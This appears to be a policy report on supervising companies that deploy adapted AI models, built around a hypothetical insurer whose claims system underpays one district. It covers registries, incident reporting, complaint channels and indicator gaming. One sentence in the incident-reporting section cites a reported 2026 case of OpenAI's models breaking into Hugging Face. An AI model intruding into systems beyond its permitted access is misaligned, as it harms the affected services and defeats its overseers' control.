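Permanent staff are the most useful kind of expert because they learn the supervisor's powers, build up experience and have no other client to please. They are also expensive. New York gave its new division an initial $4 million, or about $111,000 for each of its 36 members before the cost of computers and access to models. Frontier developers pay experienced researchers far more than that. But an inspector only needs to know how to test an adapted model, not how to train a frontier one.

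A small country's insurance supervisor may find it as hard to keep a full-time AI evaluator busy as to pay one. An evaluator who inspects four AI systems a year will spend much of the year on other work and gain experience slowly. Several supervisors could share a technical unit whose members work across insurers, banks and hospitals and see many more systems.

New York already had something like a shared unit in its technology office, but the department hardly used it. A legislator setting up such a unit should therefore not leave the decision to consult it entirely to agencies that may not know when they need help. The law could require an agency to get the unit's opinion before deciding that a tool is outside the rules or closing a case that depends on statistics. The agency would still need at least one person who could understand the opinion and challenge it.

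It may also help to have specialists work directly with inspectors. In July 2026 the NYC Mayor's Office (2026) announced five "Public Interest Technology" crews, teams of technologists who work alongside city agencies. The first went to the department that enforces Local Law 144, although its task is to build an online complaint portal for the city's rules on cancelling subscriptions. A similar portal for job applicants would fix part of the problem the Comptroller found, since complaints would no longer depend on a helpline operator knowing which agency to call.

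### The EU's expert panel

A panel of outside experts lets a regulator consult people who would not take a permanent government job. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), in June 2026 the EU appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 people with experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and AI's effects on society. The members serve two-year terms and advise the AI Office and national authorities. MLex's *EU appoints expert panels for AI Act enforcement* (2026) reports that a separate Advisory Forum has 174 members from civil society, universities and industry.

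Besides answering questions, the Scientific Panel can request information and formally alert the AI Office if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk to the EU, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. Its experts can therefore raise a problem that officials haven't noticed, which New York's technology office apparently had no regular occasion to do.

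Each EU and associated country must have one to three experts on the panel, so about half of the seats go towards meeting the minimum. At least 80% of the members must come from these countries, which leaves at most 12 places for everyone else, although many of the people who build and test frontier models work in the United States and Britain. This cap makes the panel less likely to depend on the developers' home countries, but it also excludes some of the most experienced evaluators.

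The panel is of limited help in overseeing companies like Pellworth, because its main subject is general-purpose models, and comparing insurance payments with repair bills does not require an expert on systemic risk. The European Commission also lists support for market surveillance among the panel's tasks, so a national authority could seek the panel's advice on a difficult test. But sixty part-time advisers cannot inspect thousands of downstream companies, so oversight still requires staff who can visit a claims department.

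### Accredited auditors

A supervisor can also rely on private auditors and set a minimum standard for their competence. Local Law 144 requires auditors to be independent but not to hold a licence or certificate, according to RiskTemplate. An employer can therefore hire an independent auditor who doesn't know how to do the work.

ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard published in 2025, is meant to address this. It applies to organisations that certify companies' AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures a company uses to control its use of AI. It adds AI-specific requirements, including for auditors' competence, to the general standard for certification bodies. A certifier that follows it should at least send people who understand the technology. However, they will audit the company's processes, so the supervisor would have to ask separately for auditors who know insurance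 to test Pellworth's settlements.

A supervisor that relies on accredited auditors also has to judge their reports. The 32 companies in New York had all hired auditors and published the results, and the department had to spot the problems in those results. An agency that gives up its own technical staff because private auditors will do the testing could easily end up in the same position.

The supervisor can test whether her inspectors, or the auditors she accredits, are good enough. Her technical staff could build a practice copy of a claims system and put known faults in it, such as a discount for one district, an outdated policy in the database or a log with missing entries. They would then ask a team that hasn't been told about the faults to find them. If the team finds 12 of 20, its estimated recognition rate is 60%, but with so few faults the true rate could be roughly 40% to 80%. The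 faults that every team misses would be the most useful result, because they show what the next training course should cover.

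## What should downstream companies report, and to whom?

A supervisor can visit only a few companies a year, so she learns about the rest mostly from what they send her. This information comes in four forms, and a company can be careful about one while neglecting the others. The table shows reporting that would suit an insurer like Pellworth, though current EU law requires little of it for home insurance.

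| | What the company sends | To whom | When | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Its name, the model it uses, the purpose, and whether a person approves decisions | Supervisor | Before launch, and when the entry changes | Find every user of a faulty model; choose whom to inspect |
| Documentation | A record of changes and test results | Supervisor | Before a major change, otherwise on request | Judge the testing; trace a fault to a version |
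| Incident report | What went wrong, who suffered and what the company has done | Supervisor and supplier | Within days of discovery | Stop the harm; warn other companies |
| Answers to questions | The records the supervisor asks for | Supervisor | By the deadline in the request | Check the company's account; open a case |

### Registering models and the systems built on them

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each country keep a database of frontier models. Developers would register a model before deploying it and check the entry twice a year. The entry would cover the model's size, training compute, data, security, test results and functions, and how the developer monitors it after release. Developers would not need a licence or have to meet a minimum safety standard to register.

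Under the proposal, downstream companies only have to verify that any frontier model they use is on the register. McKernon and colleagues rely on this check more than on fines, because a developer that failed to register would lose its customers. Pellworth could easily look up a model before signing a contract, but somebody who downloads weights to run at home probably wouldn't bother.

But a list of models doesn't show who uses them. A register would also have to include the systems built on those models. Other industries have registers that cover companies this far down the supply chain. In the United States, businesses that handle food must register their name, address, contact details and categories of food. Pellworth's entry could be almost as short. If a developer discovered a fault in one version of its model, the supervisor could write that same day to every insurer using that version.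 The AI Act provides for an EU database, but only for high-risk systems, so Pellworth's home-insurance system would not be in it.

China already registers some downstream services. A company that offers the public a generative AI service that can influence opinion must pass a security assessment and file the service with the Cyberspace Administration of China. A company that calls a model that has already been through this process can register its application with a local office instead. At the end of 2024 the administration counted 302 filed services and 105 registered applications, and both totals have grown since.

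The Chinese system links each registered application to an approved model, and an overseer needs that link to trace a fault. However, 105 applications is very few for a country with so many software companies, so the list must have left out much downstream use. The rules cover services for the public, so a system like Pellworth's, used only by its own staff, would probably not appear. The Chinese authorities also use the process to control political content, but another country could adopt the register without doing so.

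### Recording what changed

A register entry contains little information about how a system behaves, so the supervisor also needs to know what the company altered and what tests it ran. The AI Act requires such documentation from providers of high-risk systems and from the few companies whose modifications exceed the one-third compute threshold, but Pellworth is in neither group.

Suppose Pellworth kept a record anyway. On the day it removed the handler from small claims, it would record the old and new version numbers and the fact that the scaffold now pays claims below €2,000 without approval. It would also record which manager agreed to the change and how to restore the approval step. It would attach the results of running the complete system on past claims, including the failures and the results for each district.

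Pellworth can keep most of these entries until someone asks for them. An insurance supervisor who received an entry for every reworded prompt would soon treat them as a formality, as Gujarat's regulator did with its audit reports. She should receive entries in advance only for major changes, such as removing the handler. The model's developer needs much less, mainly notice of changes that might weaken its safeguards.

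### Serious incidents under the AI Act

The AI Act's main rule on incidents applies to high-risk systems. Under the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 73* reproduces, the provider must report a serious incident to the national authority where it happened. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to

- a death or serious harm to someone's health,
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure,
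- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, or
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission of the incident.

Deployers often notice serious incidents first. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) says a deployer should tell the provider within 24 hours, and then the authorities. If the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance by August 2025. The draft came out on 26 September, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*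 (2025), and no final version seems to have followed. The rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027, so there is still time to finish it.

Under the draft, breaches of fundamental rights are reportable only if they significantly interfere with people's rights on a large scale. Its examples include a credit-scoring system that excludes people who live in certain neighbourhoods and an insurance tool that infers hereditary conditions from pharmacy purchases and raises those customers' premiums. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act itself for being vague about when an incident becomes serious, and two companies could easily reach different conclusions about the same event.

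Pellworth would not have to report its underpayments under this rule, because home insurance isn't classed as high-risk. Even if it were, a low payment wouldn't count as property damage. The best argument for reporting the underpayments would be that they were discriminatory, if people of one ethnic group were concentrated in the affected district. Pellworth would have to investigate to find that out, and under this definition it has little reason to.

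Financial companies must also report major computer failures under DORA, an EU law on digital resilience. If the payments software stopped working for two days, Pellworth might well have to report it. But a system that still works and pays 15% too little probably doesn't count as a computer failure.

### What model developers must report

Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office. They can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, whose safety chapter includes a commitment on incident reporting. The Code's deadlines below come from act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. For comparison, the table includes the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products. Its reporting rules took effect on 11 September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure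 of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026).

| Rule | First report | Later reports |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure or widespread infringements; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious incidents | A complete report, if the first was incomplete |
| Code of Practice, models with systemic risk | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | Every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
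| Cyber Resilience Act | 24 hours | Full notification within 72 hours; final report 14 days after a fix is available, or within a month for a severe incident |

The definition of a reportable incident matters as much as the deadline for reporting it. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face was reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

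### From one company's report to a fix for others

Suppose the developer updates its model and Pellworth's system begins rejecting valid claims for water damage. Pellworth first runs the same claims through the new version and compares the answers with those it saved from the old one. It then invents a few claims that produce the error, so it can send the developer examples without revealing anything about its policyholders. Its report should include the model's version number, settings and instructions.

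The developer tries to reproduce the error on its own model. If the error occurs only in Pellworth's fine-tuned version, Pellworth probably has to repair it. If the error also occurs in the original model, other customers are at risk. The developer can then correct the model or the safeguards around it and tell everyone who uses that version. Each customer should test the correction before relying on it, since an update caused this problem. If the model's weights are published, the developer can only release a new version and hope that people replace their copies.

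Much of this depends on goodwill, because Article 73 requires the provider to report to a public authority but doesn't mention the developer of the underlying model. The safety chapter of the Code of Practice encourages developers to make it easier for downstream companies and users to report incidents to them, but it applies only to models with systemic risk. Pellworth's contract should name a contact at the developer for reports, set a deadline for replies, and require the developer to pass on warnings from other customers. A supervisor who learns of the fault should also warn other insurers directly, in case the developer is slow to admit the problem is in its product.

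### The AI Office's first questions

A regulator can also ask for information that nobody has volunteered. The AI Office first used its formal power to do this in August 2026. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, gives the date as 24 August. The date of 29 August in a law firm's article on Mondaq can't be right, because Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August that companies had already been sent the requests.

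The Commission's announcement on 1 September doesn't seem to have included the sending date. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) mentions that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, wrote about enforcement on LinkedIn on the weekend of 29–30 August. That may be where the later date came from. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so 24 August is the best available answer, though not an official one.

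More than 30 companies received requests. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Virkkunen later said about ten companies, those with the most advanced models, were asked about safety, and about 20 were asked about copyright and training data. Mondaq puts the copyright group alone at more than 30, but Virkkunen's figures fit the Commission's total better. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies.

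The safety questions covered security, testing by outside evaluators, and how developers monitor their models after release. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work. The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The European Commission (2026) says it prefers such talks and reserves its formal powers for cases where they aren't enough.

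Model providers must supply the information the European Commission requests, according to the Commission's *Article 91*, although Mätzler notes that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which makes them sound optional. A company can decline to answer a simple request about an AI system, as Mondaq explains. A request about a model has to specify what the Commission wants, why, and by when, and warn of the fines for a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer, which can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can test the model itself. A regulation that took effect on 10 August sets out how providers must give access and how the Commission appoints independent experts, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

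Article 91 covers only model providers, so Pellworth could not have received one of these letters. Its insurance supervisor would have to use her own powers, but she could make her requests as precise as Article 91 requires. She could ask for the number of claims, the average payment and the average repair estimate in each district last year, along with the complete files for 60 claims she chooses herself. She would learn much more from these than from asking whether Pellworth monitors its system for unfair settlements, because Pellworth will say yes.

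### Complaints and whistleblowers

Pellworth may also need to report its supplier. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is for companies that have built a system on someone else's model. Pellworth could complain if the developer withheld the documentation it owes its customers or, for a model with systemic risk, failed to report a serious incident. Pellworth would have to explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, give reasons for the complaint and sign the form. A well-supported complaint could lead the AI Office to question the developer.

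The company can't complain anonymously. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after it closes the file, and the company under investigation can get access to the file to defend itself. Pellworth's claims department depends on this supplier, so Pellworth would probably complain only if the relationship had already broken down. Several insurers with the same problem could reduce the risk by complaining at the same time.

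Employees of model developers have better protection. The AI Office opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025 (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026). Contractors, shareholders and managers can use it too. Users can stay anonymous and still answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Whistleblowers took a considerable risk in the first months, because legal protection against retaliation began only in August 2026, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*.

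The whistleblower tool is of little use to a Pellworth claims handler, because it covers only model providers and systems that the AI Office supervises. She would have to go to a national authority or the insurance supervisor. A policyholder has the same problem with the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*. Individuals and organisations can use it and, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, they need no professional connection to the company. But the complaint must concern a system that the AI Office supervises directly, such as a developer's own chatbot.

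Few policyholders will know whether their insurer's system runs on its own model or another company's, and they shouldn't need to know that to complain. In New York, only three of 12 test calls about hiring software reached the right department. The AI Office can refer a misdirected complaint to a national authority if the complainant consents, and it should do so routinely.

### How much goes unreported

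Medical device reporting is a discouraging precedent. Like a downstream company, a hospital uses a complicated product that another company made and sees the failures first. In 1986 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, found that less than 1% of device problems in hospitals reached the Food and Drug Administration, and that more serious problems were less likely to be reported.

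Manufacturers already had to report deaths and serious injuries at the time, but hospitals did not. If a hospital didn't tell the manufacturer about an injury, the manufacturer might have nothing to report. In 1990 Congress required hospitals to report deaths to the regulator and the manufacturer, and serious injuries at least to the manufacturer. The 1% figure is therefore too old to describe medical devices today, but it is still a good reason not to rely on a system in which only the manufacturer has to report. The AI Act does better for high-risk systems by requiring deployers to report too, but it doesn't require anyone to report on systems like Pellworth's.

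Governments have trouble even listing their own AI systems. New York State's Comptroller examined New York City's management of AI in 2023 and published a follow-up report in August 2026. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still had no complete inventory of the AI tools its agencies use. It relied on agencies to report their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary. The city has made progress since 2023 by defining AI, forming a steering committee and starting a process for assessing risk.

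The city replied that its annual report in March had listed a record number of algorithmic tools. The total alone doesn't show whether agencies were reporting more fully, using more tools, or both. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which is supposed to assess these tools and handle complaints, was due by June. The city had budgeted for six posts but had announced nothing further. If city agencies that answer to the same mayor don't produce a complete list, a supervisor shouldn't expect to get one from thousands of private companies just by sending them a form.

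Incident reports are just as easy to misread. The number a supervisor receives is

reports = incidents × share of incidents reported

Suppose insurers had 100 incidents last year and reported 10% of them, so the supervisor received 10 reports. This year they had 80 incidents and reported 30%, so she received 24. Reports more than doubled even though the systems became safer. If the supervisor punished the insurers that reported the most incidents, she would discourage the others from reporting.

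### Getting fuller and more honest reports

A company is more likely to admit a mistake if the admission doesn't automatically bring a penalty. American pilots can report their own errors to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it has learned. The aviation regulator generally waives its penalty for an unintentional breach if the pilot reported it within ten days. An insurance supervisor could similarly promise not to fine a company that promptly reports an unintentional fault and compensates the people affected. The promise shouldn't cover faults that are deliberate or concealed, or that the company keeps reporting without fixing.

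Deadlines make it harder for a company to delay reporting until it has a flattering explanation, which is why the AI Act allows an incomplete first report. However, the time limits start when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company can avoid them by not looking for incidents. Pellworth could underpay one district for years without missing a deadline. The supervisor would have to require companies to look for incidents, for example by having Pellworth compare payments with repair costs in each district every three months.

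She can also compare companies' reports with information from elsewhere. For an inventory like New York's, an auditor could search purchasing records and cloud bills for AI products that no agency had listed. For incidents, she could use complaints to an insurance ombudsman. If she has two lists that were compiled independently, she can even estimate how many incidents are on neither:

total incidents ≈ (incidents on list A × incidents on list B) ÷ incidents on both

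Suppose insurers reported 12 incidents, the ombudsman's files contain 20, and three appear on both lists. The estimated total is (12 × 20) ÷ 3 = 80, so the insurers reported only about 15% of incidents. This method, which ecologists also use to count fish, assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. But a dramatic failure is more likely to prompt both a report and a complaint, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. The true reporting rate may therefore be below 15%. The estimate is also very rough because only three incidents appear on both lists.

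### Pellworth's incident report

Suppose a roofer tells one of Pellworth's claims handlers that the insurer's payouts no longer cover repairs for customers in her district. Staff compare some settlements with local quotes and find the old discount. A useful first report to the supervisor could look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Dates | Discovered 4 May; first report 7 May; next update by 4 June |
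| System | Home-claims system, version 14, using a fine-tuned model on the host's servers. It pays claims below €2,000 without a handler. |
| What happened | The system pays too little for repairs in one district. In a random sample of 30 claims, payments were 15% too low on average. |
| People affected | About 400 claims since launch, including 150 that no handler checked. The estimated shortfall is €108,000, with a plausible range of €57,000 to €160,000. |
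| Likely cause | The training data included settlements based on the prices of a cheap repair firm that has since closed. Pellworth has not yet confirmed this by testing the original model on the same claims. |
| Action so far | Handlers now check every payment in the district against local quotes. Pellworth has preserved the model, training data and logs. |
| Still unknown | Whether other districts have the same problem, and whether the system also rejected valid claims |
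| Others informed | The host and the model's developer, without policyholders' details. Pellworth will write to the policyholders by 21 May. |

The shortfall is €108,000 (400 claims × €1,800 × 15%), assuming that a fair payment in the district averages €1,800. The range is wide because it is estimated from 30 claims. Because Pellworth reported without waiting for a better estimate, the supervisor can already make sure that it repays people and can ask for the missing tests. She could do neither if Pellworth had written only that "a limited number of outputs were suboptimal" and that it had taken corrective action.

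This fault came from Pellworth's own data, so the developer can do little about it beyond warning other customers who train models on old prices. The supervisor can do more, because other insurers probably used the same repair firm and their models may have learned the same discount. If she has a register showing which insurers fine-tuned a model on past settlements, she can ask them to check the district before their policyholders complain.

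## Which indicators show that a deployment is safe or failing?

An indicator is a number that stands in for something harder to observe. Nobody can directly observe whether Pellworth's system is safe, but the company can count complaints, settled claims and the tests its model passes. A supervisor who tracks the right numbers might notice an underpaid district long before a roofer mentions it, but with poorly chosen ones she might wrongly believe for years that the system is safe.

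Evaluators of aid projects place indicators along a chain from inputs to outcomes. Inputs are the resources used, activities are what people do with them, outputs are what the activities directly produce, and outcomes are the changes in people's lives. Pellworth's inputs include the model and the handlers' time. Its activities include testing the system and reviewing its proposals, and its outputs are settled claims. The outcome that matters is whether policyholders can afford to repair their homes.

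Every link in the chain depends on an assumption. IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI*, a blog post from a research group that works on development programmes, recommends writing these assumptions down because they are often where the chain breaks. Pellworth assumes that a settled claim pays for the repair. This is false in the underpaid district, even though the numbers for inputs, activities and outputs all look good.

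Outcomes are the most convincing evidence, but they arrive late. A policyholder may need months to get a builder's quote, complain and win, so upheld complaints are an after-the-fact indicator. An early-warning indicator changes before much harm has occurred. Approval speed might be one. If handlers approve files faster every month, they may have stopped reading them, or the system may have improved. Approval speed isn't much of a warning unless faster approvals have usually preceded more upheld complaints, which Pellworth could check in its own records.

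### Four tests for an indicator

Williams and colleagues say that a criterion for regulating downstream developers should ideally be a good proxy for risk, easy to measure, hard to game and not too broad. They were deciding which companies a law should cover, but the same tests work for indicators of how a deployment is going. An indicator is too broad if it often flags harmless cases.

| Indicator | Good proxy for harm? | Easy to measure? | Hard to game? | Narrow enough? |
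|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to adapt the model | Poor | Yes, from training records | No | No; it also catches large, harmless projects |
| Staff trained | Poor | Yes | No; people only have to attend | No; skilled staff may lack a certificate |
| Tests passed | Good for the faults tested | Yes | Only if the company can't see the test cases | Depends on the pass mark |
| Complaints | Fair | Yes | No; the company can make complaining harder | No; many concern delays or prices |
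| Incidents per thousand cases | Good, if the company looks for incidents | No | No; the company decides what counts | Yes, with a narrow definition |
| Decisions reversed on appeal | Good for decisions that people contest | Yes | Partly | Yes; someone has examined each case |

Legislators favour compute as a measure because an outsider can check it. However, Williams and colleagues point out that a company can stop fine-tuning just below a threshold, or organise its training to use less compute. They also consider the compute used to run the model. A large rise can indicate added capability, since techniques such as longer step-by-step reasoning use more compute for each answer, but many modifications cause no such rise.

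The number of staff trained has the same weakness as the attendance signatures that monitors counted in Afghanistan.

Rates are hard to interpret because they depend on the denominator. Suppose Pellworth rejects 10,000 claims, 200 policyholders appeal and 80 of them win. Pellworth has lost 40% of the appeals, but only 0.8% of its rejections have been overturned. Neither figure is the true error rate, because nobody has examined the 9,800 rejections that weren't appealed. Pellworth could also lower both figures by quietly settling appeals before anyone rules on them.

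A company can also lower its incident rate by changing the denominator. If it counts each claim as one case and has 50 incidents in 10,000 cases, its rate is 5 per thousand. If it starts counting damage to the building and to the contents as separate cases, it may have 20,000 cases and a rate of 2.5 per thousand, with the same number of people harmed. The supervisor should therefore fix the definition of a case and ask for the raw counts.

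### What happens when a number brings rewards

Andrew Natsios, who ran USAID from 2001 to 2006, argued in a 2010 essay that the demands of auditors and budget officials push aid agencies towards work they can easily count. An agency can report by the end of the year how many vaccines it delivered, but better courts or a more honest civil service may take a decade to build and are hard to quantify. Natsios thought such work often changed countries the most, and that agencies under pressure to prove results neglected it. He was not a neutral observer, since auditors had criticised USAID, but SIGAR's auditors reached a similar view of the work in Afghanistan.

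Buntaine, Buch and Parks (2014) found a related pattern in the World Bank's environmental projects. Governments and project staff were more likely to achieve and maintain targets for the form of institutions than targets for their function. A target for form might require a country to set up an environmental agency, and one for function might require that agency to enforce its rules. Functional targets are probably harder to meet, so the difference doesn't prove that anyone was avoiding real work. But it means that a supervisor who asks Pellworth to set up a fairness committee will probably get one, whether or not settlements become fairer.

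Vaccination figures became misleading once money depended on them, even though vaccinations are among the easiest aid results to count. Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines in poorer countries, introduced a scheme in 2000 that paid governments $20 for each additional child they reported as having received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis (DTP3). The reports used administrative data, which are the counts that clinics send to their health ministry.

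IHME's *Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* summarises a study by Lim et al. (2008) that compared these reports with household surveys, in which interviewers ask families about their children's vaccinations. The 51 countries in the scheme reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children, but the surveys suggested 7.4 million. By this estimate, Gavi paid $290 million when it should have paid $150 million. Sixteen countries reported more than twice the real increase, while eight under-reported it. In Niger and Mali, official reports put coverage at almost 100%, but surveys put it closer to 50%.

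Gavi suspended the payments and disputed the sums. According to Gavi's *Immunisation services support (ISS) update*, the study included two countries that had never received a reward, mixed initial grants with later rewards and relied on a model with many missing values. Gavi put the possible overpayment at $30–40 million, in eight countries, by comparing the reports with estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF. This figure may well be too low, because those estimates draw partly on what countries report and because Gavi was defending its own programme. The study's figure may be too high if household surveys miss vaccinations that mothers have forgotten, as Gavi suggested they do.

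Later research supports a smaller effect. In 2014, the Center for Global Development, a think tank, published Sandefur and Glassman's working paper *The Political Economy of Bad Data*. The paper found that the scheme's payments led 41 African countries to overestimate coverage by 5%, according to the center's *Why African Stats Are Often Wrong*.

The same researchers found a larger distortion in schools. When African governments abolished school fees and began paying schools a grant for each pupil, the gap between official enrolment and survey figures, which had been 2.4 percentage points, grew by about 10 more. Schools sent the inflated numbers to the governments, so in this case the governments themselves were misled. Similarly, if Pellworth paid handlers a bonus for each file they reviewed, managers might honestly send the supervisor a figure that the handlers had made meaningless.

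Payments can't explain all of the false reporting. *Comparison of inflation of third dose diphtheria tetanus pertussis (DTP3) administrative coverage* (Dolan and MacNeil, 2017) matched 71 national surveys with official figures for children from 2009 to 2013. Official DTP3 coverage was typically 27 percentage points above survey coverage, but the gap for other vaccines was 26 to 30 points. If the reward had been the main cause, the DTP3 gap should have been larger than the others. Official figures can therefore be badly inflated even for vaccines that never earned a country the $20 reward. Clinics may record doses wrongly, or a ministry may underestimate how many children live in an area. The data come from years after the scheme began, so they don't show whether the first payments made reporting worse.

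Such gaps can also last for years. *Estimation of Ethiopia's immunization coverage* (Pond, Bekele and colleagues, 2021) reports that data from Ethiopian health facilities implied DTP3 coverage above 95% since 2015, while surveys in 2016 and 2019 found 53% and 61%. Surveys aren't perfect either. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, three sources differ on both the level of DTP3 coverage and whether it rose or fell, according to *Changes in full vaccination coverage*. Independent figures are still worth having, because an overseer can use large discrepancies to decide which records to examine.

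### The case for keeping targets

A target can get people to do more of the work even if it also leads them to inflate the count. *Has Gavi lived up to its promise?* uses survey data, which governments couldn't inflate by misreporting, and estimates that DTP vaccine coverage rose by about 8 percentage points (uncertainty range 2 to 14) in countries eligible for Gavi's support. The estimate covers Gavi's support as a whole, so the $20 payments may have contributed little. Even so, the inflated reports don't mean that no more children were getting vaccinated.

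Payment can even make reports more accurate. IGC's *Time, incentives, and the integrity of frontline health data* describes health workers who had to report their household visits each week. About a tenth of reports were false on Monday and about two-thirds by Saturday, as the deadline approached. A constant payment for each visit reduced the number of false reports, and extra rewards early in the week produced more real visits. Workers had apparently been inventing visits because they had started too late, and the payments gave them a reason to start sooner.

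Defenders of targets therefore want to keep the reward and have someone independent check the number, so that doing the work is a more reliable way to earn the money than inventing the number. Evidence from Indonesian roads and Gujarat's pollution audits supports them, since outside checks made spending and reports more honest in both. McQueston (2014), in *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification*, cites the World Bank's recent experience with health programmes as a sign that independent verification is affordable.

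Replacing the official reports altogether would be harder. Gavi's board chose administrative data because managers need figures quickly and surveys are slow. Surveys may also be too imprecise to measure one year's progress. It would be better to use the fast figures for daily management and correct them with slower, independent ones. WHO and UNICEF do this for vaccination, and the Center for Global Development found that they still adjust just over half of the estimates from low-income countries. Pellworth's supervisor could read figures from the company's logs every month and have surveyors check a sample of them every quarter.

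### Four levels of evaluation

Aid organisations now use generative AI in tools such as maths tutors and health chatbots, and have had to decide how to evaluate it. The Center for Global Development's *Generative AI Evaluation Playbook* (2026), which 30 experts helped to write, divides evaluation into four levels.

| Level | Question | What Pellworth could measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | Does the AI system perform as intended? | Its proposed payments against an expert's, on a fixed set of claims |
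| 2. Product | Do people use it and keep using it? | The share of handlers who open its assessments |
| 3. User | Does it change what users think and do? | Whether handlers still look at the photographs and quotes |
| 4. Impact | Does it improve people's lives? | Whether policyholders can repair their homes |

The playbook also sets a minimum for each level. At the first, a team needs at least 30 to 50 test cases with ideal answers, a measure of safety, and a pass mark agreed before deployment. That is a low bar. If the system's true failure rate is 6%, the chance that it passes all of 50 randomly chosen cases is

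0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

A perfect score makes a failure rate above 6% unlikely, but a rate of 3% or 4% is still quite possible. For Pellworth, which settles thousands of claims, that could mean hundreds of mistakes.

At the third level, the minimum includes one early-warning indicator of harm and an outside check that the company's data match what happens in the world. According to the playbook, no single measure from the lower levels reliably predicts long-term results. It suggests combining several into an index, which a company would have to test against real outcomes.

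The fourth level requires a comparison with what would have happened without the system. Pellworth could send a random tenth of its claims to handlers who don't see the system's proposals, then compare the share of policyholders in each group who could pay for their repairs. It would have to keep the system unchanged during the trial or record which version handled each claim. If the handlers still remembered the closed repair firm's prices, both groups might be equally underpaid, so Pellworth would also need to compare payments with current repair costs.

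The second level suits a tutoring app, which pupils can stop using, better than an insurer, whose handlers have no choice. A handler who approves every proposal within seconds would count as an enthusiastic user. IDinsight raises a broader objection that the user and the person who is supposed to benefit are often different people. For example, midwives may perfectly use a tool that identifies dangerous pregnancies and refer more women, but the women gain nothing if they can't reach a hospital or the hospital has no beds. At Pellworth, the handlers are the users, but the policyholders are supposed to benefit.

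IDinsight therefore wants evaluators to examine the whole delivery process before they pay for an impact study. The playbook includes such process evaluations as an additional method for any level. Pellworth could do one by following 20 claims from the first phone call to the finished repair.

### Monitoring a capability across several tasks

A hospital or insurer may use one model for a dozen jobs. In *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should group tasks by capability, such as summarising, translating or extracting facts, rather than monitor each job separately. Older medical software usually did one thing, such as predicting sepsis, and became less accurate as patients changed from those in its training data. A language model uses the same abilities for many jobs, so a weakness in one ability can affect every job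 that relies on it.

In the paper's hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to summarise hospital stays, turn conversations with patients into notes, and write discharge instructions. The model occasionally leaves out information in each task, but too rarely for anyone to see a pattern. When staff look at the omissions from all three tasks together, they discover that they occur when the input is too long. Staff can then shorten the input for all three.

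Some invented figures show why combining the tasks helps. Suppose each task normally produces 10 omissions a month, and this month they produce 15, 16 and 15. If omissions occur independently, the standard deviation of a monthly count is roughly the square root of its average:

- For one task, √10 ≈ 3.2, so 16 omissions are 1.9 standard deviations above normal.
- For all three, √30 ≈ 5.5, so 46 omissions are 2.9 standard deviations above normal.

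A manager could reasonably dismiss each of the three increases as chance, but she should investigate the total.

No trial has tested the proposal yet, and Kellogg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a complete list of capabilities or agreed thresholds for raising the alarm. They also expect that some high-risk uses, such as recommending treatment without a doctor's review, will need their own monitoring.

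The method could miss problems like Pellworth's underpayments. If the company used its model to summarise claims, write letters and propose payments, combined monitoring might reveal that the model overlooks the last pages of long documents. But the old discount affects only one task in one district, and adding thousands of letters to the data would make it harder to see. Kellogg and colleagues do recommend comparing results across groups of patients, and the equivalent for Pellworth would be to compare districts within the task that sets payments.

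### False alarms when harm is rare

People can't read everything a model produces, so Kellogg and colleagues suggest that a second model screen the outputs and people review the ones it flags. This can work, but nearly everything the second model flags may be a false alarm, even if its accuracy seems high.

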